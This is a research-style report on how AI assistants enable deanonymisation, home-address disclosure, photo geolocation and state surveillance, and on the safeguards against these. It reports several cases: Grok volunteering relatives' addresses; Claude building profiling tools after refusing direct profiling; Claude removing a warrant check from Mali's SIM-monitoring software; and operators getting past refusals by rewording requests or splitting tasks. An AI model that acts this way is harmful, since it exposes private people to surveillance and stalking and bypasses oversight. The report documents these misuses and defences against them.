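For account linking, precision and recall count links between accounts instead of named people. A model that linked every account to every other would have a recall of 100% but a precision of perhaps 2%. The ordinary average of the two would be 51%, while F1 would be about 4%, because F1 is high only when both are high. But F1 treats the two as equally important, so it can't show whether a model tends to miss correct links or make false ones.

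Mythos Preview was best at linking accounts. Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more irrelevant posts and fictional activists who took more care to hide.

A typical task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person about 2.5 hours just to read. Mythos Preview produced a full assessment of a task that long in about 11 minutes on average. Anthropic did not have analysts do the same tasks, so the test can't show whether analysts would have been more accurate than the model.

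Because the data was invented, the testers knew every correct answer without spying on anyone, but the posts were repetitive and sounded artificial. The program that wrote them also determined which clues connected the accounts. Real people might leave messier clues, or contradict themselves in ways a program wouldn't imitate. Anthropic therefore treats the results as a comparison between models, not as a measure of how well any of them would do on real accounts. Wen and Li's interviews are artificial too, but they are based on real people, so their models at least had to search the real web.

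### Home addresses and phone numbers

Retrieval takes less skill because someone has already published the answer. Chen and colleagues built an agent that starts with little more than a name and an employer or university and compiles a profile from public pages. More than 90% of the facts it found were correct, and each profile took less than ten minutes and cost less than $3. The researchers assume that an attacker would get the name from a site such as Google Scholar, and academics probably have more written about them online than most people.

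In December 2025 the technology site Futurism found that Grok would do something similar for free. Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test with the names of 33 people who were not public figures. The request was often just the name and the word "address". Grok gave the correct current home address for ten of them, an old address for seven and a work address for four. In about a dozen cases it gave details of other people, often with similar names. It often added unrequested phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses, and refused outright only once. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

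The following month the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, published a comparison of four other assistants. For *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easier test than Futurism's because the request did not name anyone. Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Gemini listed several people-search sites by name, along with property, voter and court records. ChatGPT described the same kinds of source, and named ten sites when Sherman asked. Both warned about stalking and harassment.

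An assistant's behaviour can also change from one product or month to the next. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026), a report for the technology site Gizmodo, describes asking five assistants for the reporter's own phone number in May 2026. This time Grok refused, even when Novak claimed it was a matter of life and death. Claude, Perplexity and Gemini also refused. ChatGPT gave a number and an address that had once been correct, apparently from a 2016 public-records request posted online as a PDF. Few people would have found that file by chance, but ChatGPT made its contents available to anyone who asked.

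AI assistants have given out some people's phone numbers as somebody else's. Novak mentions a software developer in Israel who received customer-service calls because Gemini had given out his number. According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, published in November 2026, Gemini and ChatGPT gave a Spanish engineer's number to customers looking for pharmacies and shops, and at least eight of them contacted him within three months.

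An assistant may suggest such a search itself. Dupré (2026), in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information*, reports that Meta AI began prompting a woman to look into her family after she shared a video of herself singing with her daughter.

These are individual cases and small tests, so they can't show how often assistants disclose private details. The University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People's Real Phone Numbers* (2026) mentions that a doctoral student and two collaborators are studying how people can use chatbots to find personal information.

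### Protection by cost

Anthropic argues that most people's protection from this kind of investigation was "not secrecy so much as cost". The information was often public or cheap to buy, but a trained analyst had to find, read and connect it. Lermen and colleagues call this protection "practical obscurity". They believe that their system relies on the same clues as a skilled investigator, and that the difference is its lower cost.

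Sherman describes an earlier version of the same change. Someone looking for an address in paper files had to know roughly where the person lived, visit a government office and perhaps wait for a copy. These records were already public, but they became far more dangerous when data brokers put them online and linked them to names, because a stranger anywhere could then buy an address for a few dollars.

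The savings are largest for anyone investigating many people at once. Investigating 10,000 anonymous accounts at $1 to $4 each would cost $10,000 to $40,000. A person spending two hours on each account would need about ten years of full-time work. A government or criminal group could therefore investigate people nobody would previously have thought worth an analyst's time.

How much an assistant helps someone search for a single target depends on what the searcher already knows. An obsessed stalker may gladly spend a weekend reading someone's old posts, so the labour involved never protected that victim very well. If the stalker has a name, people-search sites already sell the address, and an assistant saves only a little money and effort. An assistant gives an individual the most new power when they have only an anonymous account, because finding the name behind it used to take real skill.

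Even when analysis is cheap, somebody still has to check the answer. Lermen and colleagues had to verify their identifications of scientists by hand. Careless users can skip that step, and a wrong answer then does them little harm but may seriously harm a stranger. An assistant also can't analyse data it can't get. People who write little remain hard to identify, and vendors' checks still restrict access to driving records and other data in permitted-purpose databases.

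## What misuse and what harmful mistakes have been recorded?

Most of the well-documented misuse is by organisations that investigate many people at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes how governments, their contractors and a surveillance company used Claude between January and July. There is much less evidence that individuals have used an assistant to find a victim. Mistakes have also hurt people, most visibly in Minneapolis in January 2026, when internet users blamed two innocent men for a shooting after Grok generated a fictitious face for the masked man who fired.

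The surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but no Fable or Mythos-class model. The operators mostly used Claude to sort posts, translate, and write reports and software, which evidently didn't require the strongest models. They may have had no reason to try Fable or Mythos, so these cases don't show that those models are harder to misuse.

### A surveillance company's pilot project

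In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a commercial platform for profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean seller of intelligence software, or to someone acting for it.

The operator gave Claude about 25 posts at a time. Claude returned details about each author, such as location, political leaning and demographic group (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora or rural), with a confidence rating for each finding. The platform also sorted Iranians abroad into supporters and opponents of the government. It produced briefings in formal Arabic, written like government reports, that broke down opinion by Gulf nationality and recommended counter-arguments. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably in the Gulf.

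Claude also wrote posts in Persian, Arabic, English and German for personas that were probably fake, on both sides of Iranian politics. The operator had more than 255 synthetic accounts, apparently for later use.

An earlier investigation, *When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), suggests what that use might have been. It describes a 93-page S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories found among leaked Colombian military files. The brochure advertised fake accounts that befriend a target, join closed groups and send links that install spyware. One diagram started from a "database of known activists". S2T did not respond to questions. A former employee said the company had pitched such methods to private clients as well as states.

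Anthropic caught the 2026 project at the pilot stage and found no evidence that the later steps had been used against real targets. Nobody has published the customer's name, the number of people profiled or how often Claude's labels were right. Some of the posts may not have come from real people, because Anthropic mentions a "synthetic training corpus" seeded with social media handles. If the platform had gone into service, an Iranian wrongly labelled as an opponent of the government could have faced serious consequences.

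Colombian intelligence analysts were sharing S2T's brochure by email in March 2022, and it already advertised face recognition and automated text analysis, so S2T didn't need Claude to enter this business. Claude did the reading and writing that would otherwise have required S2T's own software or multilingual staff. The operator still had to obtain the posts and decide what Claude should look for in them.

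### Two Iranian units and 39 accounts

Anthropic also banned 16 accounts belonging to two linked units, which it connects with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets, looking for what it regarded as opposition sentiment and for connections between users, and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

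Claude also built a web interface for Arman, the system where both units filed their results. A person's file held their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab marked "action". The officers supplied the tweets and the definition of an opponent. Anthropic doesn't report what the officers did about the 39 accounts, or how many of the 6,388 profiles Claude contributed to.

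The second unit, in the city of Qom, used Claude to engineer its software. Its main product was a Firefox extension, disguised as a tool for looking up prayer times, that collected the identities of social media users in bulk. Other tools linked phone numbers to names and unmasked users of messaging apps. These tools deanonymised people by collecting data rather than by the reasoning from clues that researchers have tested. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but agreed to many requests to write software that would do it.

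### A Chinese religious-affairs office and a recruiter in Syria

An operation that Anthropic links to the Chinese government used Claude to compile files on religious figures across Asia. The targets, some of them private citizens, included Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhist groups and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The operator chose the targets, collected personal details such as dates of birth and immigration, and supplied templates. Claude translated and summarised the sources and drafted the files. Each file had a section for *zhuashou*, or "grab handles", meaning anything officials could use as leverage over the person.

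Anthropic says that a single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that many teams of analysts once did. Its detailed account of the case describes one operator running four streams of work, but doesn't explain how Anthropic knows about the earlier staffing or arrived at the monthly figure. The account is better evidence for the claim that one person did a team's work than for the monthly figure. It also doesn't show whether officials used the leverage on anyone.

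In another case, a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used separate software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude used these messages to profile people connected with Uyghur armed units in Syria, noting who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. It also located Uyghur businesses, wrote messages in Syrian Arabic for the operator to send, and translated the replies as they arrived. The operator offered money for information about the units. Claude declined several requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic suspects that the operator passed the results to a case officer, but doesn't say whether anyone agreed to become an informant. It has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security.

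The table gives five more cases from the same report.

| Operator | Claude's part | People's part | Still unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese police academy student | Refused at first, then wrote guidance naming 10 private citizens for "control", such as coercive questioning | Reworded the request | Whether police acted on it |
| Chinese state security bureau | Wrote daily briefings and profiled activists abroad | Chose the targets and asked for the route of a protest march in Vancouver | Whether agents attended the march |
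| Iran-linked group | Ran a tool that profiled hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Supplied an existing list of targets | How the group used the profiles |
| Supporters of the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group | Helped profile people inside Iran by city, age, job, politics and arrest history | Set the political line and reviewed content | How far MEK leaders directed the work |
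| Consultant to Mali's intelligence service | Designed software to monitor about 25 million SIM cards | Had Claude remove the software's check for a warrant | How many people the service has investigated with it |

The system in Mali uses a different model, running on local computers, to write the files on individuals, so banning the consultant's Claude account did not shut it down.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases mostly fit his description, since nearly all the targets belonged to groups these governments had watched for years. But the files covered private citizens in those groups as well as leaders, perhaps partly because analysis has become cheaper.

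NTD's *A CCP Official Turned to ChatGPT for Help* reports that a Chinese official's use of ChatGPT led OpenAI's investigators to a campaign against government critics abroad, in which some operators impersonated US immigration officials. This confirms that such misuse isn't confined to Claude, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT located anyone.

### The wrong Steve Grove, twice

On 7 January 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. Users on X took frames from a bystander's video and asked Grok to "unmask" the agent. Grok replaced the mask with an invented lower face, and by that evening the pictures were circulating with the name Steve Grove.

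NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reported the next day that at least two men named Steve Grove had nothing to do with the shooting by an ICE agent. One of them publishes the *Minnesota Star Tribune*, the state's largest newspaper. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as “Steve Grove” Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes a post that urged people to "find his address and whole history", and thousands of other posts followed. Some users accused the newspaper of a cover-up and called for a boycott.

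The other man, Steven Grove, owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri. He woke to find his Facebook pages full of accusations, and he and his family received threats. He pointed out that he never goes by "Steve", doesn't work for ICE and has about 20 inches of hair. Meta removed his personal account and quickly rejected his appeal, according to *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026).

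How the name became attached to the picture is less certain. Renée DiResta, a disinformation researcher, thought that users had probably put the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Cooper and Farid's *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable for Biometric Identification* (2026) presents this as fact and cites NPR, but both NPR and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) said that the name's origin was unclear. Tuquero notes that the gun-shop owner resembles the man in the fake pictures, which gives DiResta's theory some support. A search could have led to him, and users could then have confused him with the better-known publisher.

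News organisations identified the agent as Jonathan Ross without needing an image of his face. Federal officials had said a car dragged the same agent during an arrest the previous June, and a court filing about that incident named him.

### Why an invented lower face can't identify anyone

A mask hides the mouth, jaw and most of the nose, and many different lower faces could go with the same eyes and forehead. An image model fills the gap with a plausible lower face based on the faces in its training data, but it can't recover what this particular man looks like. The result is as sharp as a real photo, so viewers can't tell from the image which half is made up.

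Emily Cooper and Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, measured how far such pictures are from the real person. They covered the lower half of 400 faces and had ChatGPT and Gemini complete them. They tested Grok on only 80 because they had to enter each picture by hand. ArcFace, a face recognition program, then turned each face into a list of 512 numbers and compared the invented version with the original:

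similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

a and b are the lists for the two faces. The score is 1 if the lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. To show what the scores mean, Cooper and Farid also compared ordinary photos of the same person, photos of strangers of the same sex and race, and photos of celebrities a magazine had paired as lookalikes.

| Faces compared | Mean similarity |
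| --- | --- |
| Two photos of the same person | 0.71 |
| Original and Gemini's version | 0.52 |
| Original and Grok's version | 0.51 |
| Original and ChatGPT's version | 0.34 |
| Two celebrity lookalikes | 0.15 |
| Two different people | 0.04 |

All three assistants produced faces that clearly resembled the real person less than another photo of that person would. The test also made a close match easier, because the upper half of each picture came from the original photo, with the same pose and lighting.

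For a more realistic test, Cooper and Farid used news photos of 91 US senators in Covid masks. They had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. Gemini's average fell to 0.38. ChatGPT's was 0.41, higher than in the first test, although Cooper and Farid write that both did worse. They didn't test Grok on real masks, so there is no direct measurement of what X users did in January.

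The generated face also changes each time. When ChatGPT unmasked the same senator 100 times, the similarity to the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who posts one such picture is showing one of many possible faces, perhaps chosen because it looked the most convincing.

The invented faces did score well above lookalikes, so they kept some real information about the person, presumably from the part of the face that was visible. Cooper and Farid did not compare the visible half on its own, so their results don't show whether the invented half helps a search or only misleads it.

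They also didn't search a gallery, so they can't say how often the wrong person would come first. Their figures do allow a rough estimate of the danger. Strangers had a mean similarity of 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two strangers in a million would score 0.41 or more, ChatGPT's average for the masked senators. In a gallery of 50 billion pictures, that would be about 100,000 pictures. The estimate is rough because it relies on the far end of the curve, where lookalikes and relatives make high scores more common than the curve predicts.

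An AI-enhanced photo can also make people doubt a correct identification. After the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025, social media users questioned whether the police had the right man, because the suspect's mugshot didn't match a widely shared surveillance photo. An AI tool had "enhanced" that photo and invented most of the facial detail.

### Stalking and fraud

Several court cases involve a stalker and an assistant, but the published details don't show that the assistant was used to find the victim. Brett Dadig, a podcaster from the Pittsburgh area, harassed 11 women so aggressively that some of them moved. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* reports prosecutors' claim that ChatGPT had encouraged him to continue his podcast and visit more gyms to meet women. He pleaded guilty to 11 counts in 2026, according to a Justice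 Department notice listed by the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI.

The OECD's *ChatGPT Cited in Stalking and Harassment Case Involving Multiple Women* (2025) classes ChatGPT as a contributing factor, not the direct cause. The same entry says that Dadig used its answers to "identify and target victims". That goes further than the advice in 404 Media's account, because suggesting gyms as a good place to meet women is different from identifying the gym a particular woman uses.

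Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* reports that a 25-year-old man in Florida, who already knew where his former girlfriend went, described her hobbies and the places she visited to ChatGPT. He also described a plan to wait for her in her gym's car park. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026) adds that in August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation. The chat records local police received contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies, so they don't show whether it helped him.

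In a third case, still only an allegation, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe says ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions. The IBTimes UK headline *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her* suggests it also helped locate her. But the claims described in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* concern OpenAI's response. Doe says the company flagged the man's account over mass-casualty weapons, then restored it after a review, even though his chats named people he was targeting. She says OpenAI warned none of them.

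An AI chatbot allegedly gave out a stalking victim's address in a 2024 Massachusetts case. 404 Media's *Stalker Allegedly Created AI Chatbot on NSFW Platform* reports that a man built the chatbot to impersonate a professor he had stalked for years, and that it could tell strangers where she lived and invite them over. He made it on a companion site, not with a general assistant, and used it to spread her address rather than find it.

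In the clearest recorded case of harm from an assistant giving out personal details, Gemini and ChatGPT mistakenly gave a Spanish engineer's phone number to strangers who were looking for shops.

Most fraud cases start from stolen data. Anthropic's August 2025 report lists a criminal who used Claude to profile victims from "stealer logs", records that malware copies from infected computers. The 2026 report describes a French-speaking hacker's shop for stolen payment cards, with an interactive map of the cardholders' addresses. The hacker used AI while developing the shop, but the addresses came with the stolen records.

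Evidence that an assistant could help a stalker is much easier to find. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?*, published in February 2026, worked out where people's photos were taken and listed doxxing, covert surveillance and threats to women among the risks. Futurism got home addresses from Grok. These tests show what a stalker could do, and requests on GeoSpy's Discord server show that some people want to do it, but neither proves that anyone has been harmed in this way.

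The lack of a clear court case is only weak evidence that this misuse hasn't happened. A victim rarely learns how a stalker found her, and police may have no reason to ask for chat records when they already have hundreds of threatening texts. Even when police get the records, as in Florida, half of the conversation may be missing.

### Why providers' reports can't give a rate

Anthropic's report doesn't give enough information to calculate a rate of misuse. It omits how many people asked Claude to locate a photo or profile a person, and what share of them meant harm. Anthropic says the cases in the report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones.

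The cases a provider detects are also unlikely to resemble the ones it misses. A government office that runs the same template every day, with instructions to serve state security, leaves an obvious pattern. Someone who uploads one holiday photo and asks where it was taken looks the same whether they are planning a trip or following an ex-partner. Operators can make their requests look harmless. An Iranian hacker in the report had nine out of ten openly malicious requests refused, but got further by splitting the work into small, ordinary programming tasks.

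Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen are researchers at Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital attacks on civil society. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (2026), they analysed the cases aimed at dissidents abroad. According to the summary in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), they argue that Anthropic's report covers only what one company could detect over a short period and doesn't show that the surveillance led to physical attacks. They add that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may have similar cases, but nobody can tell without standard reporting.

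Comparisons between companies are unreliable because the company that looks hardest for misuse and publishes most will appear to have the worst problem. A rise from one report to the next could mean more misuse or better detection. Klein told Axios that some operators move to open models when Anthropic's safeguards get in their way, so their misuse continues but no longer appears in Anthropic's figures.

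A company could better estimate the rate of misuse by having reviewers check a random sample of conversations that involve locating or profiling someone, and publishing the results with the total number of such conversations. That would still count only requests that looked harmful. To count actual harm, the company would have to know what users did after the chat.

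## What stands between a user and these abilities?

Developers can limit what people do with a general assistant in five ways: writing a usage policy, training the model to refuse, running classifiers that block certain requests, monitoring accounts and banning some of them, or giving a model only to vetted customers. Their strictest measures cover subjects such as hacking and biological weapons, while assistants answer many requests to work out where a photo was taken. The table shows roughly what each measure covers at the companies that have published details, chiefly Anthropic.

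| Barrier | When it acts | Photo location | Faces | Profiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Usage policy | Before use, but only on paper | As part of surveillance | Rules differ by company | Prohibited without consent |
| Trained refusal | When the model answers | Some models, some of the time | Strict at some companies | Uneven |
| Classifier | Before the user gets an answer | None announced | None announced | None announced |
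| Monitoring and bans | After use | Hard to spot on its own | Little published | The main measure |
| Limited release | Before anyone gets access | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

### Usage policies

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who sends Claude a request, including those who use it through a cloud company, a reseller or another firm's app. The policy prohibits non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and Anthropic treats compiling files on activists, journalists and dissidents as a breach. Asking where a photo was taken would presumably count as surveillance if the user meant to follow someone, but not otherwise.

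Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to businesses through its Azure cloud service but restricts their use for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition* describes a 2024 change to the terms, which made clear that nobody may use the service for facial recognition by or for a US police department. An earlier version of the terms barred all users from identifying or verifying people from pictures of their faces. Clearview, by contrast, makes its facial recognition tool available to police but not to the public.

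A policy only stops people who choose to follow it. The company mainly uses it as grounds for closing an account after finding a breach.

### A vetted buyer and an unexplained question

Clearview vets customers before letting them search. This shuts out people with good reasons to search, such as a freelance reporter or a family looking for a missing relative, and an approved officer can still lie about a search. But the company at least knows who its customers are and what jobs they do.

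An assistant often has only a photo and a sentence to go on. "Where was this taken?" could come from a tourist sorting old pictures, a journalist checking footage of an air strike, or a man looking for the woman who left him. A picture of a woman outside a house looks the same whether she or her former husband uploaded it.

The model can ask why the user wants to know, but it usually can't check the answer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

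An assistant can't tell a user's purpose when asked to name a face either, but a general rule is easier to write for this request. The answer always identifies a person, so a developer can tell the model never to give it, as OpenAI did in 2023. That rule disadvantaged blind users, but most people could do without the feature, and faceprint laws were another reason for the rule.

No comparable rule works for location. Most answers name a beach, a street or a town and reveal nothing private about anyone. Refusing all location requests would take a useful feature away from travellers, reporters and rescue teams. Refusing only when the photo shows a person or a home would block many family pictures, and would still allow someone's home to be located from a photo of the view from their bedroom window.

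A model could instead give a less precise answer, naming the city but not the street. *GeoCloak* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier researchers explored this kind of control. A city-level answer would satisfy most tourists and hinder a stalker who already knows which city to search. Journalists would lose more, since they often need the exact spot to verify a video.

### How often do models refuse to give a location?

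Few researchers have measured this. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways of asking GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 where photos were taken. Claude answered 29% of direct requests for coordinates. It answered more often when the request was worded differently, but still blocked some of those requests.

More than 94% of the refusals still described the location clues in the photo in detail and left out only the coordinates. Those clues might be enough for someone who knows the area to identify the place. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers have trained these models to withhold the final answer without stopping them from working it out. The researchers also found ways to make both models answer every request.

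Other models hardly refused at all. A later part of the study used photos of people in private places such as homes. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a usable location for every photo, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL Plus for 98% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 90%. The researchers did nothing to get around safeguards in these three models.

How often GPT-5 refuses seems to depend on the test. Wang and colleagues report that it rejected many of their requests, but in the earlier DoxBench study it gave a usable answer for 78% of the photos. The studies worded their requests differently, and OpenAI may have changed the model in between. A refusal rate therefore measures how one model responded to one kind of request at one time, not how often a determined user would fail.

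The safeguards also depend on which product someone uses. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to the conversation. Another company's app may use the same model without those instructions.

Assistants also vary in whether they refuse to profile people. Grok, for example, readily gave out home addresses. Even a single model can be inconsistent. Claude profiled people for the operator recruiting informants in Syria but refused to create fake personas on a large scale.

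### Classifiers

A classifier is a separate program that checks requests or answers and can block them, whatever the main model would have done. Anthropic relies on classifiers for Fable, the public version of its most capable models. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests on certain subjects to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) lists those subjects as cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's answers to train another), and does not include location, faces or profiling.

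Anthropic set these safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. The safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

In September Anthropic announced more classifiers in the same post as its photo-location results. In the conclusion, it says they detect and block requests related to weapons development, and it announces none for locating people. A reader could easily assume they also cover location, because the opening summary discusses surveillance and weapons together and then mentions new classifiers "to block such misuse". Anthropic expects the weapons classifiers to be imperfect, because much of the same engineering has peaceful uses.

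Harmless uses would be a much bigger problem for a location classifier. Suppose that one location request in 1,000 came from a stalker, and that a classifier caught 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. For every 1,000 requests, it would flag about 51, of which 50 would be harmless. These figures are invented, and a real classifier would probably do worse, since a stalker's request may look no different from a harmless one.

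Passing location requests to a weaker model wouldn't help much either. That approach works for hacking and biology because, according to Axios, Opus 4.8 can't complete the riskiest of those tasks. But weaker models can still locate photos. In Anthropic's test, Opus 5 was only about five percentage points behind Mythos 5 at locating photos to within 1 km. Opus 4.8 was not in that test and may be worse, but it would have to be far worse to offer much protection.

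### Account monitoring and bans

Monitoring usually leads to a ban only after the model has done at least some of the work. Anthropic banned the accounts in every surveillance case in its September report and improved its ability to detect the same methods. It also shared identifying details with other companies and the authorities when an operation reached beyond Claude.

Anthropic admits that its safeguards did not work consistently. In one of the cases linked to Chinese security bodies, Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention. The company is using what it learned to develop new safeguards and train its models.

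Companies can also warn one another. OpenAI told Anthropic about an operator who had resumed misusing OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to an account mass-producing political posts in Kenya. This case involved propaganda, but similar tips could expose someone who moves a surveillance project from one assistant to another.

Account bans hinder an office that needs an assistant every day more than an individual who needs it once. The office loses its working system and has to rebuild it elsewhere. Someone who wanted to find one house may already have the address by the time the account is closed.

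A company can also check its users' identities. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* describes identity checks that collect the geometry of a user's face. The Illinois act used against Clearview protects this kind of data. An Anthropic employee said the policy was unrelated to the release of Fable and Mythos. Identity checks may deter people who don't want to be traced, and they could help the police later. But they establish only who someone is, so a stalker can pass one as easily as anyone else.

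### One model with two levels of safeguards

Anthropic vets some customers in advance. On 1 September 2026 it released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, but classifiers block some work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that access was at first limited to certain US organisations.

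This comes close to what Clearview does. A biologist proves who they are and what they work on, and Anthropic then removes some of the blocks. It had a verification programme for life scientists at the release and planned to open Mythos 5.1 to cybersecurity specialists through a second one soon afterwards. The system card describes no such programme for locating photos or identifying people. (Other developers may have arrangements of their own.)

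Fable's users therefore probably get the full ability to locate photos. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the previous pair, as the same underlying model, and the announced differences between their safeguards concern other subjects. Mythos 5 located 23% of photos to within 1 km, which is a reasonable estimate of what a Fable 5 subscriber could achieve unless the model refuses. Fable was among the best models in Bellingcat's October test, so it evidently answers many such requests.

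Anthropic could treat photo location the way it treats biology. Fable might name the street for vetted newsrooms and rescue services, but only the city for other users. The company would have to decide which newsrooms and investigators to trust, including in countries where the government regards independent journalists as criminals.

### Open-weight models

Nearly all of these barriers depend on the model running on computers that the developer controls. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computer has no account to lose, and no classifier or monitor checks their requests unless they install one. The licence may prohibit surveillance, but the developer can't see whether the user complies. Trained refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they come with the download, but the user can change those parameters. The developer also can't recall copies that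 people have already downloaded.

This mattered less when open-weight models were poor at locating photos. Wang and colleagues left these models out of their main tests, saying the models could not yet locate users' photos precisely. Anthropic's results from the same month contradict this, since Kimi K3 nearly matched Opus 5 at placing photos within 1 km.

Large open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can set its own rules and monitor its customers. This restores some of the barriers for casual users but does little to stop a government that can run a model on its own machines, as Mali's intelligence service does.

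Anthropic calls for urgent research into more robust safeguards for open-weight models, and asks policymakers to consider how to make society more resilient to these models. It sells a closed model that competes with them, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise their dangers. But its test results support the narrower point that a company's safeguards can't protect anyone from people who use a different model.

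### Editing a photo before posting it

People can also try to protect their own photos. Between September and November 2026, three research groups described software that edits a photo so that a model gets its location wrong, while the scene looks much the same to people.

Wang and colleagues make slight changes throughout the picture. They use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that creates pictures by removing noise step by step. Their software puts the user's photo through part of this process. At each step it adjusts the photo so that GeoCLIP, the model that matches photos with coordinates, finds it more similar to a false location. The software tries to make this total as small as possible:

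(1 − similarity to the false location) + a × roughness + b × change in edges

The second and third terms keep the photo looking natural, and the weights a and b set how much they count. Without the method, GPT-5 placed 19.1% of photos of people in private places within 1 km of their true location. The method cut that share to 2.3%. Three expert assessors gave the altered photos more than 4.85 out of 5 on average, both for naturalness and for similarity to the originals.

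However, the edits mostly hide a photo's exact location rather than its general area. GPT-5 still placed 33% of the edited photos within 25 km, and its median error rose only from 6 km to 54 km. Wang and colleagues write in their introduction that the method moves predictions more than 2,500 km from the true location. The nearest figure in their results is 2,657 km, the average distance Qwen3-VL Plus's guesses moved when the researchers edited a set of Street View images. Those guesses were on average 1,880 km from the true location, and the other four models' guesses were much closer.

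Shi and colleagues, whose altered photos showed how much models rely on small details, change a photo's location clues instead. Their software, GeoShift, has a model list the features that should stay the same, such as climate, plants and building density, and choose a false location that shares them. The model then plans a few small edits that point to the false location, and an image editor carries them out. In a photo of a sailing ship in San Diego, GeoShift changed the ship's name from "Surprise" to "Endeavour", replaced the American flag with an Australian one and altered the signs to suggest Sydney. It also added a faint watermark naming the city.

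GeoShift cut the share of photos that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km from 25.7% to 3.8%, and raised its median error from 9 km to 1,156 km. Removing the clues worked much less well. Against GPT-5-mini, removal still left 10.9% of photos placed within 1 km, more than four times GeoShift's share. A model can still use the clues that remain after one is removed, whereas a false clue can lead it to the wrong place.

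Shi and colleagues measured the damage to the image with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR:

PSNR = 20 × log₁₀(255 / typical pixel error)

A higher PSNR means the edited photo is closer to the original. GeoShift averaged 33.8 dB, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel values. When the researchers planned the edits with a smaller open-weight model, the average fell to 19.6 dB, an error of about 27, and the protection was weaker too. PSNR is a poor guide to what people would notice, though. Changing a flag hardly lowers the score because it affects few pixels, but the photographer's friends might spot it at once.

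GeoCloak, from Xu and colleagues, usually makes the smallest change. OpenAI's o3 lists the location clues in a photo and estimates how relevant each one is. The software then ranks them:

score = 0.8 × (1 − share of the picture covered) + 0.2 × relevance

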